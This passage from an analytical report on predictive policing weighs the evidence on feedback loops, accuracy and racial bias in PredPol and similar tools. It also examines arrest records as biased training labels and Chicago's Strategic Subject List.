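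MacDonald also said that PredPol used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves", but police and outside experts told The Markup that the automatic feed included incidents reported by officers as well. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that the algorithm's data included the incidents behind arrests at one housing complex, along with emergency calls. Some of those arrests were for trespassing by people banned from the complex, an offence that officers often discover on patrol.

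Isaac and Lum give other examples of prediction spreading to offences where officers have wide discretion. Police in Kent used PredPol for nuisance crimes, and Hamden, Connecticut, sought bids for a contract to predict drug and gang activity. In a forecasting contest run by the National Institute of Justice, the "street crime" category included drugs, gambling and prostitution. A team led by PredPol co-founder George Mohler won several prizes.

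So the developers were right about the product they recommended, at least with regard to runaway feedback loops. But a few departments brought it closer to the Oakland experiment by adding an offence type to the data feed.

### Hot spots from random crime

Lum and Isaac blamed the data for the bias and said that the algorithm had merely learned its patterns. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues at the University of Southampton (2022) argued in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that the model can create bias by itself. A self-exciting model is built on the theory that one crime leads to others nearby, and they asked what it would do in a city where that theory was false.

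One simulation scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so no cell was truly more dangerous than another. Police recorded about 30% of the crimes in an ordinary cell. Each day the model predicted a crime rate for every cell, and the simulation raised the recording rate more where the prediction was higher, to represent officers finding more crime there. The increase was zero where the prediction was two or more standard deviations below average and reached its maximum at two standard deviations above.

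A feedback loop was visible by the tenth simulated day. By the 48th, the cells had split into two groups, one with many recorded crimes and one with few, although crime was still random everywhere. Cells that by chance had a few more crimes early on had drawn patrols, and the patrols' records kept them ahead. In another run, the team placed 2% of the starting crimes in 32 randomly chosen cells, then scattered all later crimes evenly. Those cells' early lead quickly became entrenched, much as the 60:40 start did in the urn.

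The team then ran small tests in which patrols produced no records. The model usually attributed the random crimes to the steady background, as it should, and no false hot spots appeared. The two groups also did not form when ordinary recording was higher and patrols could add less to it. These results weaken the claim that the model alone causes the false hot spots, since the same model produced none when patrols added no records.

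Semsar and colleagues raise the different objection that Chapman's team sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions, so hot spots could have appeared even if the model had ranked every region the same. With ten patrols and 1,600 equally ranked regions, someone has to choose which ten to patrol, and those ten will then have more records. The bias would come from the shortage of police rather than the model.

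The objection is sound in principle, but it does not fit the method Chapman and colleagues describe, in which the recording rate rises gradually with the prediction, with no cut-off at ten. A milder version does apply. The increase in a cell's recording rate depends on how many standard deviations its prediction is from the average. When all the predictions are nearly equal, a standard deviation is very small, so a cell with a trivial lead can still get the maximum increase. The simulation thus turns small differences in prediction into large differences in recording before the model has learned anything from them.

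The team did not run another method, such as a moving average, in the same loop, so they did not show that the self-exciting formula makes matters worse. They also used far more crime than a real cell would have. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell, while the burglary rates in the earlier example were a few per cell per year. The loop was weaker with realistic numbers, based on police data for Hackney (a London borough that the paper places in Kent). Recorded crime then had little relation to true crime anyway, because there were so few crimes to learn from.

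### Three methods compared in Baltimore

Lum said in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* that she would prefer police to stick to pins on a map, partly because everyone can see what the pins represent. But commanders who follow pins also send officers to places with many recorded crimes, and those officers add what they find to the records. Semsar and colleagues tested whether the older approach avoids this feedback loop.

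One study used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols from the start of 2019. It tested three methods of assigning officers to neighbourhoods. One was PredPol's published model. The other two were density maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on a longer history that began with a year of records. Each method started with the complete police records from before the simulation. After that, it received data only on crimes that simulated officers detected and, in some settings, those that residents reported.

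The team varied three things, which made eight settings:

- there were either 40 or 400 officers
- residents reported either none of the crimes or 40% of them
- the data covered either all recorded crimes or only aggravated assaults

The results are averages over 20 runs of each setting. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, two officers had a 75% chance between them, and three had an 87.5% chance.

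Accuracy meant the share of all crimes that officers detected. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and came second in the other. Its lead shrank over time, and on the last day the density map with the long history was the most accurate in six settings.

The team measured fairness in several ways. Two measures compared Black and white neighbourhoods, first by their average share of officers and then by that share relative to their share of crime. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in five of the eight settings on the first measure and six on the second. Two other measures used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to show how unevenly each method spread officers across neighbourhoods, with and without allowing for crime. PredPol spread them most evenly in six settings on both measures, and the one-month density map spread them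 least evenly in all eight.

But PredPol's allocation became less even over the 300 days in every setting. The one-month map's allocation did so in six settings, and the long-history map's in only three. This fits the urn model, in which a shorter memory makes the drift faster. PredPol used as much history as the long-history map but gave recent crimes extra weight, so the latest patrols had more influence on the next ones. Its good averages may therefore partly reflect the length of the test, and Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer simulation could change how the methods rank.

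The direction of the drift depended on which crimes the team included. PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods as the days passed when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it covered all crimes. With all crimes included, the places it most often over-policed, giving them a larger share of officers than their share of crime, were mostly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton, but they also included Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill, which are mainly Black. The feedback loop pulls patrols towards places where the records are already dense, so it does not always work against Black residents.

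Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations, so a drift towards white neighbourhoods does not mean that those neighbourhoods had more police overall. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a while because officers started out concentrated in neighbourhoods of one race and then drifted towards those of the other. If the drift had continued, the gap could have closed and then reversed.

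Some of the Baltimore results probably follow from how the team set up detection. Two officers in a neighbourhood with ten crimes detect 7.5 of them on average, while one officer in each of two such neighbourhoods detects ten in total. Spreading officers out therefore improves both the accuracy score and the evenness score, which may be why the team found that the two tended to improve together. The team found no such link between accuracy and racial fairness.

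The detection rate is also very high, since a single officer in a neighbourhood would not notice half of its burglaries and car break-ins. In the settings where residents report nothing, all new records come from patrols, which is the urn's worst case applied to every type of crime. The settings with 40% reporting are more realistic, but patrols in them still discover more crime than they would in practice.

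It is also hard to tell how much of the drift was due to feedback. Crime in Baltimore changed with the seasons during the 300 days, and the methods switched from complete records to partial ones after the first day. The officers' discoveries entered the data in all eight settings, so there is no run without feedback for comparison. Chapman's team did include such a comparison, but only on a small scale.

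Semsar and colleagues treat the police records as a complete record of crime in the city. Their simulation uses one reporting rate for every neighbourhood and type of crime, so it excludes the kind of error found in Bogotá. Such errors could add to the drift or offset it, depending on whether residents of the heavily patrolled neighbourhoods report more crime or less.

The simulated patrols also prevent no crime, as in the urn, Oakland and Southampton models. Deterrence would counteract the feedback loop. In the invented example, residents' reports put 40% of crimes on record and a patrol discovers another 4%. If the patrol also prevents 9% of crimes, the place has about as many records as it would without a patrol (0.44 × 0.91 ≈ 0.40). If it prevents more, the records fall and the model begins to send officers elsewhere. For the offence that residents almost never report, with 1% recorded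 through residents and 4% through patrols, a patrol would have to prevent 80% of crimes to keep the records from rising.

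## What happened where US police used place-based prediction

The number of crimes that real patrols prevent and the number of extra crimes they record partly determine whether the feedback loop seen in simulations also occurs in the field.

### Deterrence and detection

A patrol can change every term in the formula for recorded crime, R = C × p × q + D. If it deters offenders, the number of crimes (C) falls. But residents who see officers more often may report more of the crimes against them (p), and nearby officers may record more of those reports (q) and discover more incidents themselves (D).

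Patrols can deter crime, but they can also lead police to record more of the crime that still occurs, and police records show only the net result. If a street has as many records after the patrols start as before, the patrols may have had no effect, or deterrence may have offset the extra recording.

Victimization surveys can separate the two effects because they count crimes whether or not the police know about them. *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (Levitt, 1998) used surveys of 26 large US cities from the early 1970s to test whether victims report more crime where there are more officers per resident. They seemed to for most offences, but the effect was small. In a city with 10% more officers, victims would report 26.4% of household thefts instead of 26.0%. After Levitt allowed for differences in crime rates and in who the victims were, the effect was statistically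 significant only for robbery. National survey data from 1973 to 1991 gave slightly larger estimates, which were not statistically significant.

Levitt also tried a method that needs no survey. Police learn of almost every murder, so if extra officers lead to more reporting or recording of other crimes, the number of other recorded crimes per murder should rise. In 59 cities between 1970 and 1992, this ratio rose clearly for rape, assault and burglary. It did not rise for car theft, which most victims already report because insurers require it. The method works only if extra officers reduce murder and other crimes by the same proportion. If they prevent murders more effectively than burglaries, the ratio will rise even if reporting and recording stay the same.

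Levitt averages his estimates and concludes that each additional officer leads to reports of roughly five serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. This could contribute to a feedback loop if the added reports outnumbered the crimes that the officers prevented. His estimate from the city surveys implies that doubling the number of officers would raise the reported share of burglaries by about 6%, so recorded burglaries would still fall if the officers prevented more than 6% of burglaries. His estimate from the murder ratio, which also captures changes in police recording, implies that they would have to prevent about 24% for the records to fall. Both estimates describe whole cities with permanently larger forces, and a patrol car that visits one block for twenty minutes may have a different effect.

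The effect of policing on crime records also depends on the type of crime. *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All* (Vollaard and Hamed, 2012) compared police records with survey answers in 21 areas of England and Wales from 2001 to 2008. Both sources gave similar estimates of the effect of extra police on property crime. Extra police also reduced violent crime, but police records hid much of that reduction because the share of violence that was recorded went up with police numbers. An earlier working paper, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime* (Vollaard and Hamed, 2009), attributed this increase to how police recorded violent incidents, not to any change in how often the public reported them.

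These results suggest that feedback is a smaller risk for maps of burglary and car theft than for maps of assault. They provide little evidence about drug possession, because it has no victim to interview in a survey.

### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues ran their Los Angeles trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. The divisions' test periods partly overlapped and added up to 510 days. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately mapped boxes for officers to patrol, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew which kind they had.

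The algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did. On days when officers used its map, 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles happened inside its boxes, compared with 2.2% inside the analysts' boxes on days when officers used the analysts' map.

The trial is best known for a 7.4% reduction in crime. The researchers calculated this by fitting a line that relates the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing crime on the two kinds of day. On the algorithm's days, every extra 1,000 minutes went with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 that the line predicts with no patrols in the boxes. The same calculation for the analysts' days gives a reduction of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

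The random draw decided which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went there when they had spare time, and they probably had more of it on quiet days. Days with more patrol could therefore have had less crime even if the patrols prevented none. This problem affects days with either map, so it does not explain why the reduction looked larger with the algorithm's map. Chance could explain that difference. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, later wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

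A simpler test is to count the crimes on each kind of day, because the draw made the days comparable. The published totals give these averages:

| Division | Days with each map (algorithm, analyst) | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62, 62 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70, 82 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117, 117 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Across the three divisions, crime was about 1% lower on days assigned to the algorithm. With about 2,000 crimes on each set of days, chance could easily produce a difference of 6% in either direction. The trial was therefore too small to confirm or rule out the advantage of about four percentage points that the fitted lines suggest.

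Five of the seven researchers, including PredPol's two co-founders, held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. They disclosed these ties in the paper.

One comparison from Southwest is direct evidence on whether patrols reduce or increase recorded crime. The algorithm chose boxes every day, but on some days officers received the analyst's map instead. On those days, 46 of the division's 986 crimes (4.7%) happened in the algorithm's boxes. On days when officers were told to patrol the boxes, 38 of 981 crimes (3.9%) happened there. If the patrols had discovered many burglaries and car thefts, the share should have risen. The fall is consistent with deterrence, but the counts are so small that the real change could have been anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of about a quarter.

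### Arrests during the trial

Brantingham and colleagues used the same random draw to test whether the algorithm led to biased arrests. They found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested between days when police used the algorithm and days when they did not. Total arrests in each division also did not rise on days when police used the algorithm.

Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests with the algorithm's map as with the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher level of crime in the algorithm's boxes. In Southwest, officers made 10.7 arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the algorithm's boxes and 10.3 in the analyst's. The figures were 5.6 and 7.0 in North Hollywood, and 8.5 and 14.9 in Foothill.

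The study found that the algorithm did not make the ethnic mix of arrests detectably worse than an analyst's map did. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show the arrests were fair. The analysts also worked from police records, so if both maps sent officers to Latino streets too often, the test would find no difference. The researchers also had no data on people officers stopped or searched but did not arrest.

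The extra arrests would have affected the Los Angeles model's predictions only if they led to new records of burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle. An arrest for drugs or on an old warrant would not have changed the next day's map. In a department that added drug offences to the model's data, a drug arrest could have raised the predicted rate for the map cell where it took place.

### Why the trial could not detect long-run feedback

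The algorithm and the analysts drew on the same police database. If officers following the algorithm's map discovered a burglary on Monday, the record could influence both maps on Tuesday. Any feedback would therefore have affected both maps, and much of it would have cancelled out in the comparison. Deterrence could also carry over. If a burglar who saw a patrol on Monday stayed away on Tuesday as well, when officers were using the analyst's map, some of the drop in crime would be wrongly attributed to that map. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a patrol fades within about two hours, but suggest that later trials could leave gap days between the two maps or switch them weekly.

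The Foothill trial also lasted only 172 days, while the model learned from the previous 365 days of data. Even on the trial's last day, more than half of the model's data came from before the trial began.

To measure feedback, researchers would need to assign whole areas to different methods for several years, train each model only on records from its own areas, and compare the results with a source that does not depend on patrols, such as a victimization survey. None of the trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Pittsburgh did this.

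### Shreveport and Pittsburgh

The National Institute of Justice funded a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and, according to the R Street Institute, had the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluate the results. RAND compared police districts that used predictions to plan operations against property crime with similar districts that used ordinary crime maps. It found no detectable reduction in crime. The trial involved only a few districts, so it could have missed a modest effect, and commanders did not follow the plan consistently. The result is therefore weak evidence that the predictions were useless, but it does not support the claim that they worked.

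Pittsburgh's results were much more favourable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University predicted hot spots of serious violence, and police sent extra patrols to some of them, changing which hot spots received patrols over the course of a year. Recorded serious violence fell by about a quarter in the hot spots that received patrols. Officers made only four arrests in about 20,000 patrols.

The patrols made too few arrests for those arrests to have added many crime records, although officers can also record crimes without arresting anyone. Vollaard and Hamed found that extra police in England and Wales increased the share of violence that was recorded. If the same happened in Pittsburgh, the true fall in violence there may have been larger than the recorded fall.

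Unlike the Los Angeles trial, the Pittsburgh trial compared hot spots that received extra patrols with hot spots that did not. It is good evidence that patrols can reduce violence in places with a lot of it, but it does not show that a prediction model chooses those places better than an analyst would. The researchers were also testing prediction models they had designed themselves.

### Where PredPol's predictions fell

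Most departments that bought PredPol did so without running a trial. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 US agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. Reporters matched each prediction to a census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. They then took the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest, and compared their residents with the whole population that the agency served.

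| Residents | Agencies where their share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Agencies where it was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Households with incomes below $45,000 were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. But across all block groups, the link between the number of predictions and residents' race was fairly weak, with a median correlation of 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for white residents. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend, and in some of them many predictions fell on car parks at shopping centres in wealthier, whiter areas.

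MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that the software had no information about who lived in an area. He said any places that received more boxes did so because residents there were "reporting crimes at a higher rate". He also called the data incomplete and erroneous, partly because it included test predictions the company generated after some contracts ended. Reporters had already removed predictions from outside the contract dates.

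The company's founders had found a similar disparity in a 2018 study. They estimated that the algorithm would have sent two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents of Indianapolis as to white residents. MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol had not given the study to its customers because it was independent academic work.

The journalist Jesse Singal (2022), in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, called the investigation misleading and argued that it showed very little. The investigation does have a serious gap, because the reporters had no measure of how much crime really happened in each area. The prediction counts can't show whether Black and Latino neighbourhoods received more predictions because they had more crime, because victims there reported more of it, or because officers discovered more of it.

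The counts also exaggerate differences in predicted crime, because only cells with predicted crime above the cut-off get a box. Over 29 months, the software made about 2,900 predictions for the Buena Vista housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. That is 19 times as many predictions, but the predicted amount of crime was not necessarily 19 times as high.

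The investigation still shows who would have received extra patrols if departments had followed the software's recommendations. This matters even if every prediction was accurate, because being watched and stopped by police is itself a burden on residents.

### Did officers follow the predictions?

A feedback loop can form only if officers act on the predictions, and many apparently did not. The Los Angeles police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations, compared with an average of twenty minutes in the trial. Officials in some other cities told The Markup that officers often drove to the predicted locations to do their paperwork.

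Reporters also obtained records of more than 270,000 arrests from 11 agencies. Arrests were more common in the areas with the most predictions, but within those areas the arrest rate was about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. This suggests that PredPol mostly directed officers to places where they were already making arrests. The records show no sign that a prediction led to a burst of new arrests, but this is weak evidence because nearly every agency refused to say when officers had visited the boxes.

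When reporters later asked the other 37 agencies whether any arrest had resulted directly from a prediction, none could name one. Officers may not have known or recorded why they were on a particular street. Even so, these accounts make it unlikely that PredPol changed patrols everywhere as much as the simulations assume. Where officers ignored the boxes, earlier patrols could still have biased the records, but the software was not adding to the bias.

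### A test in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, provided an unusual chance to check PredPol's accuracy. The police had paid for the software but said they never used it to direct patrols, so when a predicted crime didn't occur, the reason could not be that the prediction had sent officers there and deterred it.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018. Officers were in the predicted box at the predicted time in only 129 cases, which the police described as coincidence. Reporters excluded those cases and checked whether each of the remaining 23,631 predictions matched a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted place and shift. They used boxes of 600 by 600 feet, slightly larger than PredPol's own, to allow for imprecise addresses.

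Fewer than 100 predictions matched, a success rate of under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software predicted together, and 0.1% for burglary. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cited these figures as evidence that the software was unreliable.

The success rate was bound to be low because the software made so many predictions. It issued 80 a day, while police recorded about one crime a day of the types it was predicting. Even if each of the 336 recorded crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%. The Los Angeles trial had a similar rate. On the days when officers there used the algorithm's map, 81 crimes happened in roughly 8,700 boxes, or 0.9%.

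The share of crimes that the predictions matched is more informative. They matched 34 of the 336 crimes (10%). For robbery and aggravated assault, they matched 20 of 139 (14%). Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the boxes for those two crimes took up roughly 2% of the city at any one time. By this rough calculation, the software matched about seven times as many of these crimes as random boxes would have. For burglary, it matched 8 of 116 (7%) with boxes covering about 3% of the city, which is only about twice as many as random boxes would have matched.

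The Markup describes the software as only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems fair for burglary and too harsh for robbery and assault. But random boxes are easy to beat, since anyone who knows Plainfield could avoid its quietest streets. The police chief of Elgin wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department raised this with the company, the company warned that the software might not work especially well in places with little crime.

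Like the accuracy tests in Los Angeles and Kent, the Plainfield test counted only recorded crimes. The police also listed only the most serious offence in each incident, which could have hidden a few more matches. The company did not respond to the findings.

Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said the department hardly used the software, if at all, and so got rid of it. The first year cost $20,500. Yet the company's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who said that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and that one robbery happened ten feet from a predicted location. Guarino said he did not know of the incident.

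### After PredPol

Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the financial pressure of the pandemic. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to try the software, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. Most of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021 said they no longer used PredPol. Police in Decatur, Georgia, still used it and said that, alongside officers' own knowledge, it helped them use patrols efficiently.

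PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and began to sell itself as a broader system for managing patrols. In a 2022 sales pitch to police in San Ramon, California, only the most expensive of three packages included automatic daily patrol guidance. San Ramon bought the cheapest package.

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol system, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. It already owned a prediction product, HunchLab, a former rival of PredPol that it had acquired in 2018.

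Geolitica and SoundThinking advertised that their systems could include elements of risk terrain modelling, a method developed at Rutgers University. It combines crime records with land-use data to find features of places that are associated with crime. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many aggravated assaults happened on vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

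Risk terrain modelling can suggest responses other than patrols, such as a new building or a street light, which do not generate crime reports as patrolling officers do. But the method is still trained on recorded crime, and adding land-use data does not correct for missing records.

Place-based prediction still has supporters. In July 2026, the R Street Institute called it a natural extension of hot spot policing and said it held promise if agencies checked that their tools worked and adopted safeguards against misuse. Outsiders often cannot make those checks because no national register lists the departments that use such software or the data they feed into it. Activists in at least six cities told reporters in 2021 that they had not known their police used PredPol. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, refused to confirm that it was a customer, although the company had been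 sending it predictions since April 2019.

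## Arrests and unlawful policing as training data

PredPol's makers said they did not use arrest data. Person-based systems depend on it because an arrest gives police a named individual to score, which most reports of burglary or theft do not.

### What an arrest measures

A burglary can enter the records even if police never find the burglar. An arrest also requires officers to identify a suspect and decide to detain them. Leaving wrongful arrests aside for now, the chance that police arrest a particular person is

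P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

The last term is the chance of arrest once the person has committed an offence. It depends on how hard the offence is to solve, whether witnesses help and how much effort the police make.

Take two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, who each have a 20% chance of committing a minor assault this year. Between 2007 and 2016, police made an arrest in 54% of the simple assaults they recorded in the Nashville area, but in only 26% of those in Memphis. At those rates, the chances of arrest are:

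- Nashville: 0.20 × 0.54 = 10.8%
- Memphis: 0.20 × 0.26 = 5.2%

A model that predicted arrests perfectly would give the person in Nashville twice the score for the same conduct. After ten such assaults each, the person in Nashville would have about five arrests on average, and the person in Memphis would have fewer than three. Models usually take past arrests as an input, so the input and the label would be wrong in the same direction.

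### Arrests for violence, by race and place

The figures for the two cities come from *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 US states, each with one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or white. Police often have a description of an offender they never catch, so the researchers could calculate how many of the offenders of each race the police arrested.

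Earlier researchers had treated arrests for violence as nearly free of racial bias, partly because the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues found large differences:

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
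| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the gap comes from where the offences happened. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within Memphis and within Nashville. But Memphis, where arrests were much less common, had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

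Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them find a suspect. The data could not show which explanation is right. Some forces may also have left out incidents that led to no arrest, which would inflate their recorded arrest rates. When the researchers controlled for the details of each incident, the estimated effect of the offender's race was small, and its direction depended on which incidents they included. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that arrest rates vary by place than that race itself affects the chance of arrest.

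On these figures, a tool trained on arrests for assault would tend to underestimate the risk from offenders in Memphis, most of whom were Black. The harm would fall on their victims, who were also mostly Black. Drug arrests may well be biased in the opposite direction, exaggerating offending by Black people, as Oakland's records suggest. A tool trained on arrests for any violent crime would also underestimate the risk of rape relative to aggravated assault.

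### When more information makes a model worse

Developers could add location to a model's inputs so that it can learn the difference between Nashville and Memphis. This would help the model predict arrests but could make it worse at predicting offences, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) demonstrate in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

Suppose people in two neighbourhoods offend twice a year on average, though some offend more than others. Police make an arrest after half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter of those in the second. One person from each neighbourhood has a single arrest from last year. In the second neighbourhood, where police miss more offences, one arrest is stronger evidence that someone offends often. With some standard assumptions about how offending varies, the expected numbers for next year are:

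| Neighbourhood | Expected offences | Expected arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed (arrest after 50% of offences) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lightly policed (arrest after 25% of offences) | 2.4 | 0.6 |

(The inputs are invented. The calculation treats offences as random events, with individual rates that follow a gamma distribution with a mean and variance of 2.)

A model that includes the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, so it gives the higher score to the person who is likely to offend less. A model that includes only past arrests gives both people the same score, which avoids ranking them in the wrong order.

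Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the inputs already in the model and Z the input that developers are thinking of adding. They should leave Z out if, on average,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

The condition is that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z is associated with more of the proxy but less of the real outcome, or the reverse. The researchers prove that the model without Z then has a lower mean squared error on the true outcome, provided that the larger model's predictions are linear in Z. In the example, Z is heavy policing, which is associated with more arrests but fewer offences among people with the same record. If the heavily policed neighbourhood really had much more offending, Z could be associated with more of both, and adding location could help.

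Developers can tell from their data whether a feature such as location is associated with more or fewer arrests, but not whether it is associated with more or fewer offences, because nobody observes every offence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest data for 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, but had to simulate offending. Leaving out location improved the predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it improved the predictions when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. The simulations don't determine which assumption is true of the county.

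Their evidence from health care is stronger because the data included the outcome that mattered. They trained models to predict patients' medical costs, a common proxy for medical need, and then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. A model with 128 measures of current health found more of these patients than one that also included past costs, age, sex and race. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to have lower medical costs than equally sick white patients.

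A person-based system can leave out location, but a place-based one cannot, since places are what it ranks.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police began scoring people in 2012, with models from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The scores were meant to show how likely someone was to be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the fifth version:

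- the number of times the person had been shot
- the number of times they had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- their age at their latest arrest
- the trend in their involvement in crime
- their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs
- any gang affiliation

The sixth and last version, which had a new name, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for a minor traffic offence. People who had been shot but never arrested did not, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they arrested. Yet according to a press analysis that the AI Incident Database reproduces, being the victim of a shooting or an assault predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession. The department therefore excluded many of the people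 to whom its best predictor applied.

A widely repeated criticism of the list, that it included many people who had never been arrested or shot, is probably wrong. Upturn (2017), a non-profit that studies technology and justice, put their number at 127,513 and reported that about 90,000 of them were rated high risk. This contradicts the inspector general's account. A likely explanation is that the public data counted only arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, so a person arrested only for shoplifting would appear to have none.

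Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation evaluated a 2013 pilot in which the list contained 426 people. They compared these people with similar people who were not on it, and examined the city's murder trend. The pilot did not reduce gun violence, and people on the list were as likely to be shot as the comparison group. Those on the list were 50% more likely to have a contact card, which officers fill in after a street stop. Being on the list directly affected only arrests.

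This could have created a feedback loop around people instead of places, since new arrests for violence or weapons can raise a person's score. But the evaluation did not find that the extra police contact caused the extra arrests. The loop also could not have run between August 2016 and January 2019, because the department did not update the scores during that time.

Most officers received no guidance on what to do with the list, so the pilot tested how Chicago used the scores more than whether they identified the right people. It also tested only the first version, and the department was using the fifth by the time RAND published its results.

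The Chicago Office of Inspector General objected that the models treated every arrest as proof of an offence. An arrest still counted if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Someone who received an official warning because of their score could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The office took no view on whether an arrest by itself helps to predict shootings. An arrest may do so even when the person is innocent, for instance because police make many arrests where shootings are common. That predictive value could justify offering the person help, but not charging them more harshly.

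Some people who used the scores misunderstood them. One district commander thought about 95% of those with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3% as gang members. Police also shared scores with the county sheriff and prosecutors without any rules for their use. The department shut down the programme on 1 November 2019.

### Thirteen places with records of police misconduct

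The formula for the chance of arrest left out people who had done nothing wrong. Even a low rate of wrongful arrest can matter a great deal, because most people do not commit crimes. Suppose 2% of residents commit an offence in a year and police arrest half of them, while wrongly arresting 1% of everyone else. Then 1% of residents are rightly arrested and 0.98% wrongly, so almost half of the arrests in the training data are of innocent people. (These rates are invented.)

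In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing around the time of an official investigation, court order or settlement over corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. They compared the dates of the misconduct with what they could learn about each system's data. In nine jurisdictions, police records from the period of misconduct were available to the system. In the other four (Baltimore, Ferguson, Milwaukee and Maricopa County), the evidence was unclear.

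The availability of data for training does not mean it was used, and the evidence varies among the nine jurisdictions. For Suffolk County, New York, the evidence consists of media reports of a system whose maker the researchers could not identify.

Police misconduct can keep real crimes out of the data or add false ones. In New York City, some commanders discouraged people from reporting serious crimes, and some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Other abuses, such as excessive force during a lawful arrest, may not change the crime data.

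The link between unlawful policing and predictive systems is clearest in Chicago. The Justice Department found a pattern of unconstitutional force between 2011 and 2016, and described false police reports that had led to wrongful arrests and convictions. The city's *Strategic Subject List* dataset covers arrests from August 2012 to July 2016, entirely within that period, so the prediction system used arrest records from a police department with proven misconduct. Richardson and colleagues infer that the list reflected the misconduct, and point out that 56% of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has counted how many of the arrests were unlawful or recalculated the scores without them.

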